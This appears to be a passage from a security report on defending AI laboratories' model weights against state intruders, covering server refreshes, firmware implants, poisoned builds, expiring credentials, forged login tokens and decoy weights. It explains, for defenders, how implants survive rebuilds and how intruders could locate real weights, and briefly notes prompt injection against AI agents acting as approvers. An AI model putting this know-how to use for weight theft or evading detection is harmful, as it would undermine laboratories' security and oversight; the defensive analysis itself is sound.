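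A student project provides clearer numbers about a different benefit. As *The INSuRE Project* (2017) recounts, three students at UT Dallas, working with Argonne National Laboratories, switched a website between the Apache and Nginx web servers at random intervals of 15 to 60 seconds. They then launched simulated attacks:

| State of the website | Switching | No switching |
|---|---|---|
| Running normally | 76% | 13% |
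| Slow | 14% | 7% |
| Down | 10% | 80% |

The improvement is large, but it is in website availability, and the students ran the attacks themselves. Both servers delivered the same WordPress application, so switching between them would not remove a WordPress flaw that leaked data.

### Moving services and splitting model files

Moving a service from machine to machine can make theft of its secrets more likely. Suppose a service holding a secret can run on any of 10 servers, and an intruder secretly controls one of them. If the service stays on one server chosen at random, the chance that the intruder controls that server is 10 percent. If administrators choose a server at random 20 times, the chance that the service runs on the intruder's server at least once is about 88 percent (1 − 0.9²⁰). Anderson and Mitchell, in *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, also found that some settings in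 their mathematical model of moving defenses reduced security. Bardas, Sundaramurthy and colleagues, in *MTD CBITS*, call moving an entire IT system at once "very challenging", even with the automation that cloud services provide.

File size is not the main obstacle to moving an AI laboratory's models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Copying it at full speed takes about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link and less than 3 minutes over a 100-gigabit link, so a laboratory could move it every hour.

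Frequently moving a laboratory's weights would probably be a mistake. An intruder who can use the laboratory's storage system can look up the file's new location, as the BRICKSTORM operators probably could with virtual machines. Every move also exposes the weights to another machine and may leave a copy behind. Moving a 2-terabyte file every hour would create 48 terabytes of internal traffic a day, and a thief copying the file once to another internal machine would add only about 4 percent. That copy would be much easier to notice in a laboratory that rarely moves its weights.

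Splitting the file across 10 servers, with 200 gigabytes on each, is also feasible. But it would not stop a thief who can use a stolen login to reassemble the pieces, and if the pieces are unencrypted, someone who steals nine of them has 90 percent of the weights.

A better method is to encrypt the file and split the key. When a secret is split cryptographically so that any two of three parts recover it, each part is usually as large as the original. Splitting the model this way would take 6 terabytes, while splitting a 32-byte key takes 96 bytes. The laboratory can then keep the parts of the key under different administrators and leave the encrypted file where it is. This protects stored copies and backups, but it does much less for a model in use, because the chips need the decrypted weights to run it.

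## Refreshing machines from a trusted copy, and what survives it

Refreshing a server means rebuilding it from a trusted copy. This erases software an intruder installed, even if nobody has noticed the intrusion, whereas moving the service to a new server leaves the intruder in place on the old one. Refreshing fails if the intruder has tampered with the copy, is hiding somewhere the rebuild does not reach, or can break in again through the same vulnerability.

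### The steps of a refresh

A refresh starts from an image, a file containing an operating system, applications and settings ready to copy onto a machine. Engineers usually write a recipe, which a build server follows to download the listed software with its latest patches and produce the image.

A signing service then hashes the image and signs the hash with a private key. If anyone later changes the image, the signature no longer matches. The signature does not show that the image was clean when the service signed it.

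The organization has to keep the image where an intruder cannot replace it. NIST's *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting CUI* (2025), the draft of Revision 3, gives write-once media and offline storage as examples of trusted sources. These are safer than an ordinary file server but less convenient, because staff have to store a new image there whenever they add patches.

When the machine starts, it first runs a small program in its firmware. Under Secure Boot, each program checks the signature of the next one before running it, until the operating system has started. If an intruder controls the first program, the later checks are worthless. This is one reason Ross and colleagues consider it more secure to start the chain of checks in hardware. The 2025 draft has separate requirements for checking software at startup and protecting boot firmware.

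The machine then collects the keys and data it needs and begins to serve users. The keys should come from a separate service, because anyone who stole an image containing them could use them against every machine built from that image. Once the machine is serving users, an intruder can attack it again. At the end of its life, the machine stops accepting new work, finishes what it has started and sends its logs elsewhere. Management software then deletes the machine.

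### Four ways to refresh

With immutable infrastructure, engineers never change a running server. To install a patch, they build a new image, start new servers from it and delete the old ones. A container is a smaller unit that packages one program with the files it needs. Many containers on a machine share the same kernel.

Yih Huang and Arun Sood of George Mason University developed a more aggressive method, self-cleansing intrusion tolerance (SCIT). It runs several virtual copies of a server and keeps some online while it replaces the others with clean copies. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) call the period each server spends online its "exposure time".

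| Method | When the replacement happens | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic reimaging | On a schedule the organization chooses | Firmware, unless the organization reinstalls it too |
| Immutable infrastructure | With each new version | The physical machine and the software that runs virtual servers |
| Short-lived containers | Often when a task ends | The shared kernel and the machine beneath it |
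| SCIT | Every 4 hours in one test | The physical machine and the software that runs virtual servers |

Immutable servers may run for six months if the team releases nothing in that time, so the organization also needs to set a maximum server age. Amazon's Lambda service, which runs small programs on demand, stops each run after at most 15 minutes, but it may reuse the same environment for the next run. Files that an intruder leaves there can also remain after the run ends.

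All four methods also leave data stored elsewhere in the organization unchanged. If an intruder adds an administrator account to an online shop's database, the account will remain after every web server is replaced. Stolen credentials survive a rebuild too.

SCIT can rotate servers quickly only if they handle short tasks. Sood (2010) bases the exposure time on the length of the longest transaction. A website that answers each request in a second could rotate every minute, but a file transfer or VPN session may last for hours, and SCIT's developers did not intend it for such services. This is a serious gap, because VPN gateways are among the devices that state groups most often attack.

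Nagarajan and Sood, in *SCIT Based Moving Target Defense Reduces and Shifts Attack Surface*, describe a laboratory attack that used ready-made exploits against a web server. Switching to a clean copy took 44 seconds. If the switch came while the intruder was guessing passwords, the intruder had to find the new server and start guessing again, which took another 166 seconds. The intruder lost more time than the switch took, but if the server stayed online for four hours between switches, an intruder who needed three minutes to get back in would still control it for about 99 percent of that time. If it stayed online for only one minute, the same attack would never finish.

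Nagarajan and Sood also counted the parts of a system that an attacker might use, such as open ports and running services. The count rose from 1,537 to 1,565 after four hours of use and to 1,699 after 32 days. However, the count treats every part as equally dangerous, and about half of the 32-day growth came from windows on the screen. They ran the test on a Windows Vista laptop, which they say was not meant to resemble a real server. The test shows that rebuilding reverses the gradual buildup of changes, but it did not measure intrusions.

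### How often to refresh

Suppose intruders break into a machine at random times, at an average rate of L break-ins a year, and administrators refresh it every T years. At time t after a refresh, the chance that nobody has broken in yet is e^(−Lt), so the chance that an intruder is present is 1 − e^(−Lt). Averaging this over the whole interval gives the share of time that the machine is compromised:

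share compromised = 1 − (1 − e^(−LT)) ÷ (LT)

The table compares a machine that has one new break-in a year with one that has an unpatched hole, through which the intruder returns an average of one hour after each refresh.

| Refresh interval | One break-in a year | Return within an hour on average |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 37% | 99.99% |
| Monthly | 4.1% | 99.9% |
| Weekly | 0.95% | 99.4% |
| Daily | 0.14% | 95.8% |
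| Hourly | 0.006% | 37% |

When break-ins are rare, the share of time an intruder controls a machine is roughly LT ÷ 2, where L is the rate of break-ins and T is the interval between refreshes. Halving the interval therefore halves the intruder's time, and weekly refreshes are very effective. When the intruder can return within an hour, even daily refreshes achieve almost nothing. An organization that doesn't know how the intruder first got in would then gain more from finding out than from rebuilding more often.

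The left-hand column also assumes that break-ins happen at times unrelated to the refreshes. An intruder who breaks in right after a refresh has access for the whole interval, rather than half of it on average, which roughly doubles the 0.95 percent for weekly refreshes. Randomizing the schedule does not fix this, because an attacker who can see when a server restarts can still break in just afterward and have access, on average, for a full interval.

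Refreshing a machine also fails to evict an intruder who has a foothold elsewhere. The BRICKSTORM operators typically kept two or more backup footholds. If administrators rebuild servers one at a time, an intruder on a server not yet rebuilt can reinfect the others as soon as they return. SCIT has the same weakness when its servers share a flaw, because some are always online while others are being replaced. Rebuilding a whole group at once prevents the servers from reinfecting each other but takes the service offline, unless the organization first builds a complete second group and keeps it isolated from the first.

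### Interrupting a theft

Refreshing can also interrupt a theft in progress, if copying the data takes longer than the intruder has before the next rebuild. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the time it needs depends on the speed of the connection:

| Speed of the theft | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Most that can leave in one week | Most that can leave in one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 76 terabytes | 10.8 terabytes |
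| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 7.6 terabytes | 1.1 terabytes |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 756 gigabytes | 108 gigabytes |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 76 gigabytes | 10.8 gigabytes |

At 1 gigabit a second, a weekly or daily rebuild will almost always come too late. At 1 megabit a second, a thief who loses access after a week has copied less than 8 percent of the terabyte. That could still be disastrous if the data are emails or designs, but if they are model weights, it might not be enough to run the model.

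Rebuilding prevents the theft only if the thief also cannot resume copying where it stopped. If the thief can return an hour after each weekly rebuild, a 93-day theft would be interrupted 13 times and take about 13 hours longer. The thief could avoid even that delay by first copying the file to a machine that administrators rarely rebuild.

The most data that can leave through one foothold is the connection speed multiplied by the refresh interval. To keep this below 10 gigabytes, or 1 percent of the terabyte, a laboratory with a connection of 1 gigabit per second would have to rebuild the machine every 80 seconds. If it limited the connection to 1 megabit per second, rebuilding every 22 hours would be enough. Limiting outgoing traffic is therefore likely to be much easier than rebuilding faster, at least for machines that rarely need to send much data.

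### Implants that outlast a patch or reboot

Attacks on Cisco firewalls show how an incomplete refresh can fail. In September 2025, CISA's *ED 25-03*, an emergency order to US federal agencies, described a widespread campaign that used zero-days against Cisco's Adaptive Security Appliances. The attackers altered read-only memory, which holds the code that starts the device, so that their access survived reboots and software upgrades. According to CISA, Secure Boot on the newer Firepower devices would detect this change. The order told agencies to upgrade devices that showed no sign of compromise and permanently disconnect those that Cisco was about to stop supporting.

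On newer devices, the same attackers used FIRESTARTER, a backdoor that can survive firmware patches and reboots. CISA (2026) and the NCSC published an analysis of it in April 2026. Installing the September fixes closed the original vulnerabilities, but intruders who were already inside could return through the backdoor. Hackread's *Cisco Firewalls Hit by Stealthy FIRESTARTER Backdoor* reports that they did so as recently as March 2026, about six months after the fixes.

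According to Cisco's threat research group, Talos, the FIRESTARTER backdoor survives a normal reboot by acting when the device signals its running programs to stop. It then saves a copy of itself under the name of a log file and adds itself to a list of startup commands. After the restart, it loads into memory, restores the original list and deletes its program file. An administrator who inspects the startup list at any other time may therefore find nothing wrong.

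Cisco confirms that unplugging the device removes the FIRESTARTER implant, which cannot save itself when power is cut without warning. Cisco does not recommend this as the main remedy because it can corrupt the disk. It strongly recommends reimaging the device with a fixed release. If a compromise is confirmed, it also tells customers to distrust every setting and replace all passwords, certificates and keys. Otherwise, restoring the old settings from a backup would give the intruder the same keys again.

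FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for US government use, ordered providers to patch affected devices and then physically unplug them, even if they found no sign of compromise. This counts as a refresh here because it did not depend on detecting the intruder. Detection was uncertain because Cisco's test looked for a process with a particular name, which the company warned the attackers could change.

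Other appliances have needed stronger remedies. In 2023, Barracuda told customers with compromised email gateways to replace the devices, whatever patches they had installed. In early 2024, CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect Ivanti's VPN gateways and to reset and rebuild them before reconnecting them. CISA later reported that, in its laboratory, an attacker could keep control of an Ivanti device through a factory reset. Ivanti replied that it knew of no customer device on which this had worked. Even so, customers usually cannot inspect a sealed appliance well enough to know whether a reset has restored everything.

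Devices that no longer receive patches are a simpler case because they have no clean and safe image to restore. Jacobs reports in *CISA is ordering US federal agencies to remove outdated routers and firewalls* that agencies have 18 months to remove all such equipment from the edges of their networks.

### Below the operating system

On an ordinary computer, a firmware implant can survive a rebuild because most rebuilds replace only what is on the disk. In 2018, the security company ESET described LoJax, the first such implant found in real use, and attributed it to the Russian group Sednit. LoJax reinstalled malware in Windows each time the computer started. It was stored in a memory chip on the motherboard, so replacing the hard disk did not remove it. ESET advised victims to rewrite the chip with clean firmware or, if that was impossible, replace the motherboard. Secure Boot could have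 blocked LoJax because the implant had no valid signature.

BlackLotus, which ESET analyzed in 2023, got past Secure Boot by bringing its own copy of an old Windows startup program that had a known flaw and a valid Microsoft signature. Microsoft had fixed the flaw more than a year earlier, but computers still accepted the old version. Wiping the disk completely could remove BlackLotus, but an intruder could then use the old program again. The National Security Agency advised administrators to update their recovery media as well as their running machines, since rebuilding from old media would restore the flawed program.

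A hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines on a physical server, and it can read and change everything inside them. In 2022, Mandiant reported that intruders had disguised backdoors as ordinary software packages for VMware's hypervisor and used them to run commands inside the virtual machines. Deleting and recreating those machines every hour would not have removed the backdoors. The remedy is to reinstall the hypervisor from clean media.

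Most servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the main one or reinstall its software remotely. iLOBleed, an implant that the Iranian security firm Amnpardaz described in 2021, hid in the controllers of HPE servers. It blocked firmware updates while reporting that they had succeeded. A laboratory that owns its servers can put these controllers on a separate network and rewrite their firmware with special equipment. A laboratory that rents servers from a cloud company usually cannot see the controllers and has to rely on the company to take these steps.

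### Poisoned images

If an intruder gets into the build system, each refresh installs the intruder's software again. Russian intelligence officers placed malware on the build server of SolarWinds, whose Orion program many organizations used to manage their networks. When the server began to build Orion, the malware replaced a source file with one that contained a backdoor, and restored the original afterward. SolarWinds signed the result and distributed it in 2020 to as many as 18,000 customers, although the intruders used the backdoor against far fewer.

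A customer who reinstalled Orion every week from the official, signed copy would have reinstalled the backdoor each time. CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect or switch off the affected versions. Frequent refreshing makes an attack like this spread faster, because a compromised image reaches every machine within one refresh interval. Releasing a new image to a few machines first would slow the spread, but it helps only if somebody notices the problem before the other machines receive the image.

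Independent builds offer better protection. Two build servers, run by different administrators, each build the image from the same source code, and the signing service signs it only if the two hashes match. An intruder on one server could stop new images from being signed but could not add a backdoor to a signed image. This method requires reproducible builds, in which the same source always produces an identical file. Engineers often have to remove timestamps and other small variations to achieve this. Comparing hashes does not help if the intruder has changed the source code that both servers use.

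### The evidence a rebuild destroys

Rebuilding a machine removes the intruder, but it also erases the malware, the contents of memory and the local logs. Without this evidence, investigators may never learn how the intruder got in or what was stolen. The way in then remains open, and refreshing the machine achieves little if the intruder can return the same way within an hour.

Switching off a compromised device can remove an implant that exists only in memory, but it also destroys what may be the only copy investigators can study. CISA's orders therefore put collecting evidence first. In 2025, it told federal agencies to copy the memory of their Cisco appliances and submit it for analysis. If the analysis found a compromise, they had to disconnect the device from the network but leave it on. A 2026 order on Cisco's SD-WAN systems, which manage connections between an organization's sites,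 likewise listed snapshots and logs before patches, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive to Secure Cisco SD-WAN Systems*.

For scheduled refreshes, the cheapest precaution is to send logs to a separate system as they are written. Saving the memory of every machine before each rebuild would cost much more. If 1,000 servers with 512 gigabytes of memory each were rebuilt daily, the snapshots would take up 512 terabytes a day. They would also contain passwords, keys and, in an AI laboratory, possibly model weights, so they would need as much protection as the servers. It is more practical to save memory from a random sample of machines, plus any machine that has triggered an alarm.

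### Training jobs that run for months

Training a large AI model can occupy thousands of chips for months, and the job usually stops if one server is taken offline. Training programs save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model from which they can resume. A refresh planned for just after a checkpoint therefore loses little work, and its main drawback is the time the chips spend idle.

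Suppose that saving a checkpoint, rebuilding all the servers and restarting the job takes 30 minutes. Doing this every week would take up 0.3 percent of the training time, and doing it every day would take up 2.1 percent. Rebuilding the servers one at a time could interrupt training for far longer. If a cluster has 1,000 servers and each replacement pauses the job for five minutes, a full round pauses it for 83 hours, about half the week. Rebuilding them all at once loses less time and also prevents an intruder on one server from reinfecting another that has already been rebuilt.

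A weekly rebuild therefore seems acceptable if it really takes 30 minutes. The larger risk may be that a cluster this size fails to restart smoothly, which could extend the pause to a day. A laboratory could rebuild during stops it already has to make for repairs, but the time between rebuilds would then depend on how often the hardware fails.

The checkpoint survives every rebuild. Some common file formats, including Python's pickle, can run code when a program opens them, so an intruder who alters a checkpoint could regain control of the rebuilt servers. The laboratory can avoid this by using a format that stores only numbers and by signing each checkpoint. Signing helps little, however, if the intruder already controls the server that creates the checkpoint and requests the signature.

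### Measured boot and attestation

A laboratory that cannot rebuild a machine often can at least check what it started with. Secure Boot blocks programs that lack a valid signature. Measured boot lets them run but keeps a record of them in a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Before each program starts, the previous one calculates its hash m and sends it to the chip. The chip combines m with the value r that it already holds:

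new r = H(r ‖ m)

H is a hash function, and ‖ means joining two values. Software cannot set r directly, so a malicious program that starts later cannot remove an earlier entry. Changing any program, or the order in which the programs start, gives a different final value.

Attestation lets another computer check the result. The checking computer sends a random number, and the TPM signs it together with r, so an intruder can't replay an old answer. If r matches the value expected for an approved image, the checking computer can release the keys that decrypt the model weights. A machine with altered startup software would get no keys, even if its screen and logs looked normal.

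Comparing the hash of each startup program with a list of expected values could catch an attack like BlackLotus. The old startup program it used had a valid signature, but its hash differed from that of the current version, so a checker that accepted only the current version would have detected it. The list is hard to keep up to date because every firmware update changes the expected values, and a laboratory with many kinds of server needs a list for each. An administrator who responds to repeated false alarms by accepting unknown values removes most of the protection.

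Attestation solves only part of the problem for training jobs. The boot record of a server that started 60 days ago describes the software it loaded then. Malicious code that an intruder placed only in memory yesterday, like the BRICKSTORM login filter, would not change that record. Linux can extend the record by measuring each program file before it runs, but code injected into a program already in memory is still not measured. Attestation also depends on the first program in the chain reporting accurately, and it cannot remove an intruder it detects. It is most useful for checking that a rebuild succeeded and deciding which machines need another one soon.

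### Evidence from real networks

The case for refreshing rests mainly on how it works and on laboratory tests such as those by Nagarajan and Sood. To show why limiting an intruder's time matters, Nagarajan and Sood cite an average of more than 34 days between a compromise and its discovery, from Verizon's 2013 data breach report. That average does not show whether organizations with scheduled rebuilds had shorter intrusions. Neither do Mandiant's median dwell times, which combine organizations that rebuild regularly with those that do not.

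Comparing those two kinds of organization would also be misleading unless researchers accounted for their other defenses. A company that can rebuild all its servers every week probably has a good inventory, automated patching and well-organized backups, any of which could shorten an intrusion. It may also discover fewer intrusions because its rebuilds destroy the evidence.

An organization can test its own refreshes more directly. A red team could place harmless implants in several locations, such as a server's disk, a startup script, an application's database and the firmware of a spare machine, without telling the administrators where. After the next scheduled refresh, the team would check which implants still worked and time how long it took to regain access where they didn't. The test would measure how much of the system a rebuild reaches and how soon an intruder can return, both of which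 are guesses in the model. It would not show how often state groups break in.

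## Credentials that expire and privileges granted only on request

Stolen credentials still work after a rebuild because their rights usually come from an entry in a central directory, such as membership of a group that can access any server. Security staff call permanent rights "standing privileges."

Ephemeral credentials and zero standing privileges address different parts of this problem. Even if a password changes daily, a thief who steals it can use all of the account's permanent privileges until the next change. Temporary privileges are also weak protection if a thief can use a stolen password to request them again.

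### How a temporary grant works

Suppose an engineer has to repair a storage server. The engineer asks an access service for two hours of administrator rights on that server and gives a reason. The service checks that the engineer belongs to the responsible team and is using a company laptop, then sends the request to a colleague for approval.

After the approval, the laptop creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one and sends the public one to the access service. The service returns a certificate, a signed statement that the holder of the private key may log in to that server as an administrator between 2 and 4 p.m. The server checks the signature and the time, and it will not accept the certificate after 4 p.m., so nobody has to remember to cancel it.

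However, many servers check a certificate only at login, so a session the engineer opens at 3:59 could stay open all night unless the server ends sessions when the certificate expires. The access service logs the request and the approval, and the server logs what the engineer does. Both should send their logs to a separate system, since an administrator could delete records kept on the server.

Programs need credentials too, and many keep a permanent key in a file. With workload identity, the platform running a program instead issues a signed statement identifying the program, which the program exchanges for a credential that might last an hour. This leaves no permanent key to steal, but malicious code running inside the program can make the same exchange.

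If the access service breaks down, nobody can get administrator rights, including the people who have to repair it. Organizations therefore keep a few emergency accounts with permanent rights, often called "break-glass" accounts. They can lock the hardware keys for these accounts in a safe, set an alarm for every login and replace the credentials after each use. As with a honeytoken, the alarm should produce few false positives unless staff start using the accounts for convenience.

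### How much exposure a time limit removes

If rights are granted only on request, an administrator who needs powerful rights for 2 hours a week would have them 1.2 percent of the time (2 ÷ 168 hours) instead of 100 percent. A thief who tries the account at a random moment would have the same 1.2 percent chance of finding the rights active. If the access service grants rights in eight-hour blocks, a single block each week raises that chance to 4.8 percent.

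The risk to the whole organization falls less. If 50 administrators each use their two hours at unrelated times, at least one of them has powerful rights about 45 percent of the time (1 − 0.988⁵⁰).

An intruder already on an administrator's computer can also wait for the next grant and use it. If the administrator has one two-hour grant at the same time every week, the chance that it overlaps with the intruder's stay is (length of stay in hours + 2) ÷ 168, up to a maximum of 100 percent:

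| Length of the intruder's stay | Chance of overlapping with a grant |
|---|---|
| A moment | 1.2% |
| 1 hour | 1.8% |
| 1 day | 15% |
| 3 days | 44% |
| 1 week | 100% |

The median espionage intrusion in Mandiant's 2025 investigations lasted 122 days, long enough for a user who is granted privileges weekly to receive them 17 times. Temporary privileges therefore do little to stop a patient intruder who has reached that user's computer, but they limit the intruder to short, logged periods and to the systems each grant covers. They are much more effective against someone who has only a copy of an old credential.

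### Thefts of tokens and keys

In October 2023, intruders broke into Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses. They used a token stolen there to enter the Okta system of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. In *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise*, Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues reported that a prompt response had contained the attack.

Cloudflare had replaced thousands of exposed credentials but missed one token and three service accounts because staff wrongly believed that nobody used them. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, describes how an intruder, probably working for a state, used the missed token and accounts in November to reach the company's internal wiki, bug database and source code.

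Automatic expiry would probably have prevented the November intrusion. The intruder entered the wiki 28 days after the Okta attack, so credentials that lasted a week would already have expired. If the credentials had lasted 30 days and were stolen at random points in that period, about 7 percent would still have worked. Automatic expiry also does not require staff to know which credentials are in use.

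Expiring credentials would have helped much less once the intruder was inside. A day after entering the wiki, the intruder created an account that looked like a normal employee's, as a backup in case Cloudflare canceled the stolen one. Six days later, the intruder installed remote-control software. Both the backup account and the software would have remained after the original credentials expired. Cloudflare discovered the intrusion on November 23, when the intruder added the stolen service account to an administrator group and set off an automatic alert. Staff deactivated that account 35 minutes later, but needed another 48 minutes to find and deactivate the backup. Cloudflare then replaced more than 5,000 credentials and reimaged every machine in its global network.

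Expiring credentials offer less protection when attackers can renew them, as in the 2025 thefts through Drift, an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft. Customers had used OAuth, which gives an application tokens instead of a user's password, to connect Drift to their client records in Salesforce. Access tokens typically expire within hours, but an application can use a longer-lived refresh token to get new ones. According to The Hacker News (2025), the thieves took refresh tokens too, so short-lived access tokens would not have stopped them. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

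According to Salesloft's account in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the intruder had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruder used the tokens from at least August 8 to August 18, and that Salesloft and Salesforce revoked them all on August 20. Whether shorter-lived refresh tokens would have helped depends on how long the intruder could keep collecting new ones from Drift, which is hard to judge from outside. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account.

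The intruder then searched the stolen records for passwords, tokens and long-term Amazon keys that could open the customers' other systems. Expiry could have done more to limit the damage here, because a key pasted into a support request a year earlier would have been worthless if it had lasted only an hour.

In 2026, an attack on Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security, showed how replacing credentials can fail. Intruders stole credentials in late February. Aqua disclosed the incident on March 1 and began replacing the credentials, but did not revoke all the old ones at once. OSV's *CVE-2026-33634*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, explains that the intruders could have used a token that still worked to steal the new credentials. On March 19, they published a malicious version of Trivy and redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a related tool to credential-stealing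 malware. Microsoft (2026) observed the campaign spread within days to two other projects, including LiteLLM, which developers use to connect applications to language models.

Aqua could have closed this gap by revoking every old credential before issuing new ones, though its own systems would have stopped working until the new ones were in place. One-hour tokens would also have helped, because any stolen on March 1 would have expired long before March 19. Aqua Security (2026) lists moving away from long-lived tokens among its responses. Trivy's users would have benefited less from short-lived tokens, since the malware ran inside their build systems and could take whatever credentials were active. BoostSecurity's *AquaSecurity's Trivy Supply Chain Compromise Incident Response Guide* (2026) recommends short-lived credentials because they limit the damage, but notes that an attacker can still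 steal a live one.

### When the intruder can issue credentials

Temporary credentials make the system that issues them a single point of failure. A thief who steals the access service's signing key can create certificates for anyone, for any server and for any length of time, whereas stealing the engineer's certificate and private key gives only two hours on one server.

Golden SAML is the best-known attack of this kind. SAML is a standard that lets a company's login server confirm employees' identities to outside services. When an employee logs in, the server writes an assertion containing the person's identity and an expiry time, and signs it with a private key. An email or cloud service checks the signature and admits the employee. In a Golden SAML attack, the intruder steals the private key and signs forged assertions away from the login server. A forged assertion can name any administrator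 and state that the person has already passed multifactor login.

To stop an intruder who forges login assertions with a stolen signing key, the organization has to replace the key and make every connected service stop trusting the old one. Changing the administrator's password does not help because the forger does not need it, and a short expiry time does not help because the forger sets it. The intruders behind the SolarWinds attack forged assertions at some of their victims. In CISA's BRICKSTORM case, the intruders also took cryptographic keys from a login server that issues such assertions.

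Services accept such forgeries because they usually check only a token's signature and contents. Sophos explains that this way, the login server doesn't have to share a constantly updated list of genuine tokens.

Microsoft suffered a similar attack on a much larger scale in 2023. Storm-0558, a group linked to China, used one of the company's signing keys to forge tokens and read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government investigation, found that the key dated from 2016 and was still valid, though Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. The company replaced these keys by hand, and stopped in 2021 after a major outage linked to the process. It had no automatic alert for old keys. A separate flaw allowed a key meant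 for consumer accounts to open business and government mailboxes.

The Board concluded that the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys. That is true of this key, but by the end of the review Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained it. An intruder with continuing access to the signing system could have stolen each replacement. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, so monthly replacement would still have forced it to steal more than one key.

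The Board recommends replacing keys automatically every month and using separate keys for different customers, so that a stolen key exposes fewer of them. It also recommends that issuers record every token they create and reject any token without a record. This check would have blocked Storm-0558's forgeries, and Google already uses it where possible. The check does not work for outside companies' services that rely on the cloud provider's logins. Some providers also put private data in genuine tokens, so that a forgery without the data can trigger an alarm.

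Another defense is to keep the signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key. An intruder who controls the login server may still be able to make the device sign a forged assertion, but cannot steal the key and keep forging assertions after being removed from the network. The Board acknowledges that these devices may not be practical at the scale of the largest cloud services.

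The Board recommends that each provider use common software libraries to check tokens, which goes against the usual argument for diversity. Microsoft's services used several different libraries, which made it harder to apply the same checks everywhere and to repair the flaw. Each additional variant gives an intruder another chance, just as each additional readable copy of a secret does.

### Device-bound tokens and two-person approval

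Most tokens work for whoever holds them. A device-bound token works only with a private key stored on the user's device, so a thief who copies the token to another computer cannot use it. Hardware login keys protect the login in a similar way, and Prince and colleagues credit them with helping to stop the intruder from getting further into Cloudflare. But hardware keys could not protect the stolen service accounts, because those accounts belonged to programs and a hardware key needs a person to press its button.

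Neither measure stops an intruder who works through the user's own computer. Two-person approval can help because the intruder must also deceive someone at another computer. It protects more when the second person approves a single action, such as copying a named file to a named server, and the system refuses everything else. If that person instead approves two hours of general access for a genuine repair, an intruder on the user's computer can use the time for something else.

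### Credentials held by AI agents

Time limits are less useful for AI agents, which act quickly and may work around the clock. An agent that needs its rights for 20 hours a day has them 83 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent for the administrator. Restricting what each credential can do is therefore more important, for example by allowing an agent only to read one code repository for one task.

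The thefts described above already involved AI agents. Drift was an AI agent with access to many companies' records, and the intruder wanted its tokens. In the Trivy attack, according to Snyk, the intruders published a malicious code editor extension that tried to abuse AI coding agents on developers' computers. Such agents often run with the developer's own access, so whoever controls the agent can reach everything the developer can. Giving each agent its own identity and narrower rights would limit the damage and make its actions easier to distinguish in the logs.

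Requiring a person to approve every request from an agent would probably fail, because someone who receives 200 requests a day will stop reading them. A laboratory could issue low-risk credentials automatically and reserve human approval for a few actions, such as copying model weights. A second agent built on the same model would be a poor substitute for the human approver, since a prompt injection that works on the first agent may also work on the second.

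### Laboratories' rules for access to weights

AI laboratories have published only brief descriptions of these rules. In 2024, OpenAI described an internal service that requires several people to approve access to storage containing model weights. Grants for sensitive resources expire unless someone renews them. In May 2025, Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections, a stricter set of safeguards for more dangerous models. They include more than 100 security controls, among them two-party authorization for access to weights.

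Both descriptions come from the companies themselves and omit details that would show how strict the rules are, such as how long a grant lasts, how many employees can request one and how often approvers refuse. OpenAI added that an outside security consultancy had conducted penetration tests of its research environment, but it did not include the results. Without results that cover the approval system, outsiders cannot check whether it works.

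Anthropic's May 2025 policy also stated that its ASL-3 security standard did not aim to stop "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have permanent access to systems that process the model weights or who can request temporary access. This exclusion did not cover outside intruders, but an intruder who controls the computer of an employee entitled to request access can wait until it is granted and then use it.

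Rules for employees also don't cover the servers that answer users' requests, which need decrypted weights for as long as they run and receive them without a person's approval each time. An intruder who controls one of these servers can reach the weights without waiting for an employee's two-hour access window.

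## Decoy and canary model weights

An AI laboratory can use four kinds of deception against a thief who wants its model weights. It can plant decoy weights, which are false model files, and raise an alarm when somebody reads them. It can leave false credentials beside the real weights. It can turn the real weights into canary weights by hiding a mark in them, then look for that mark in suspicious models. Or it can put a different mark in each copy to find out which one leaked.

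| Method | What reveals the theft | When |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy weights | Somebody reads or copies the false file | Before or during the theft, if the thief touches a decoy |
| False credentials | Somebody tries to use them | Usually before the thief reaches the weights |
| Canary weights | The laboratory tests a suspicious model and finds its mark | After the theft, or never |
| A different mark in each copy | The laboratory reads the mark in a leaked copy | After the theft, or never |

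Only decoy files and false credentials can interrupt a theft, because a mark exposes the theft only after somebody finds the stolen model and tests it.

### Telling a decoy from the real file

Suppose a laboratory stores one real model file among K decoys, and a thief cannot tell them apart. The first file the thief copies is a decoy with probability K ÷ (K + 1), which is 50 percent with one decoy, 75 percent with three and 90 percent with nine. An alarm when copying starts would give the laboratory some time to respond, since 2 terabytes take more than four hours to copy even at 1 gigabit a second.

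This calculation does not apply to an intruder who already controls part of the serving system. The machines that answer users' requests load the real weights whenever they start, and their settings specify which file to load. An intruder who reads those settings can go straight to the real file, so the chance of an alarm falls from 90 percent to zero, however many decoys there are. An intruder can also see each file's size and date in the storage system without opening the file, which is enough to identify a carelessly made decoy.

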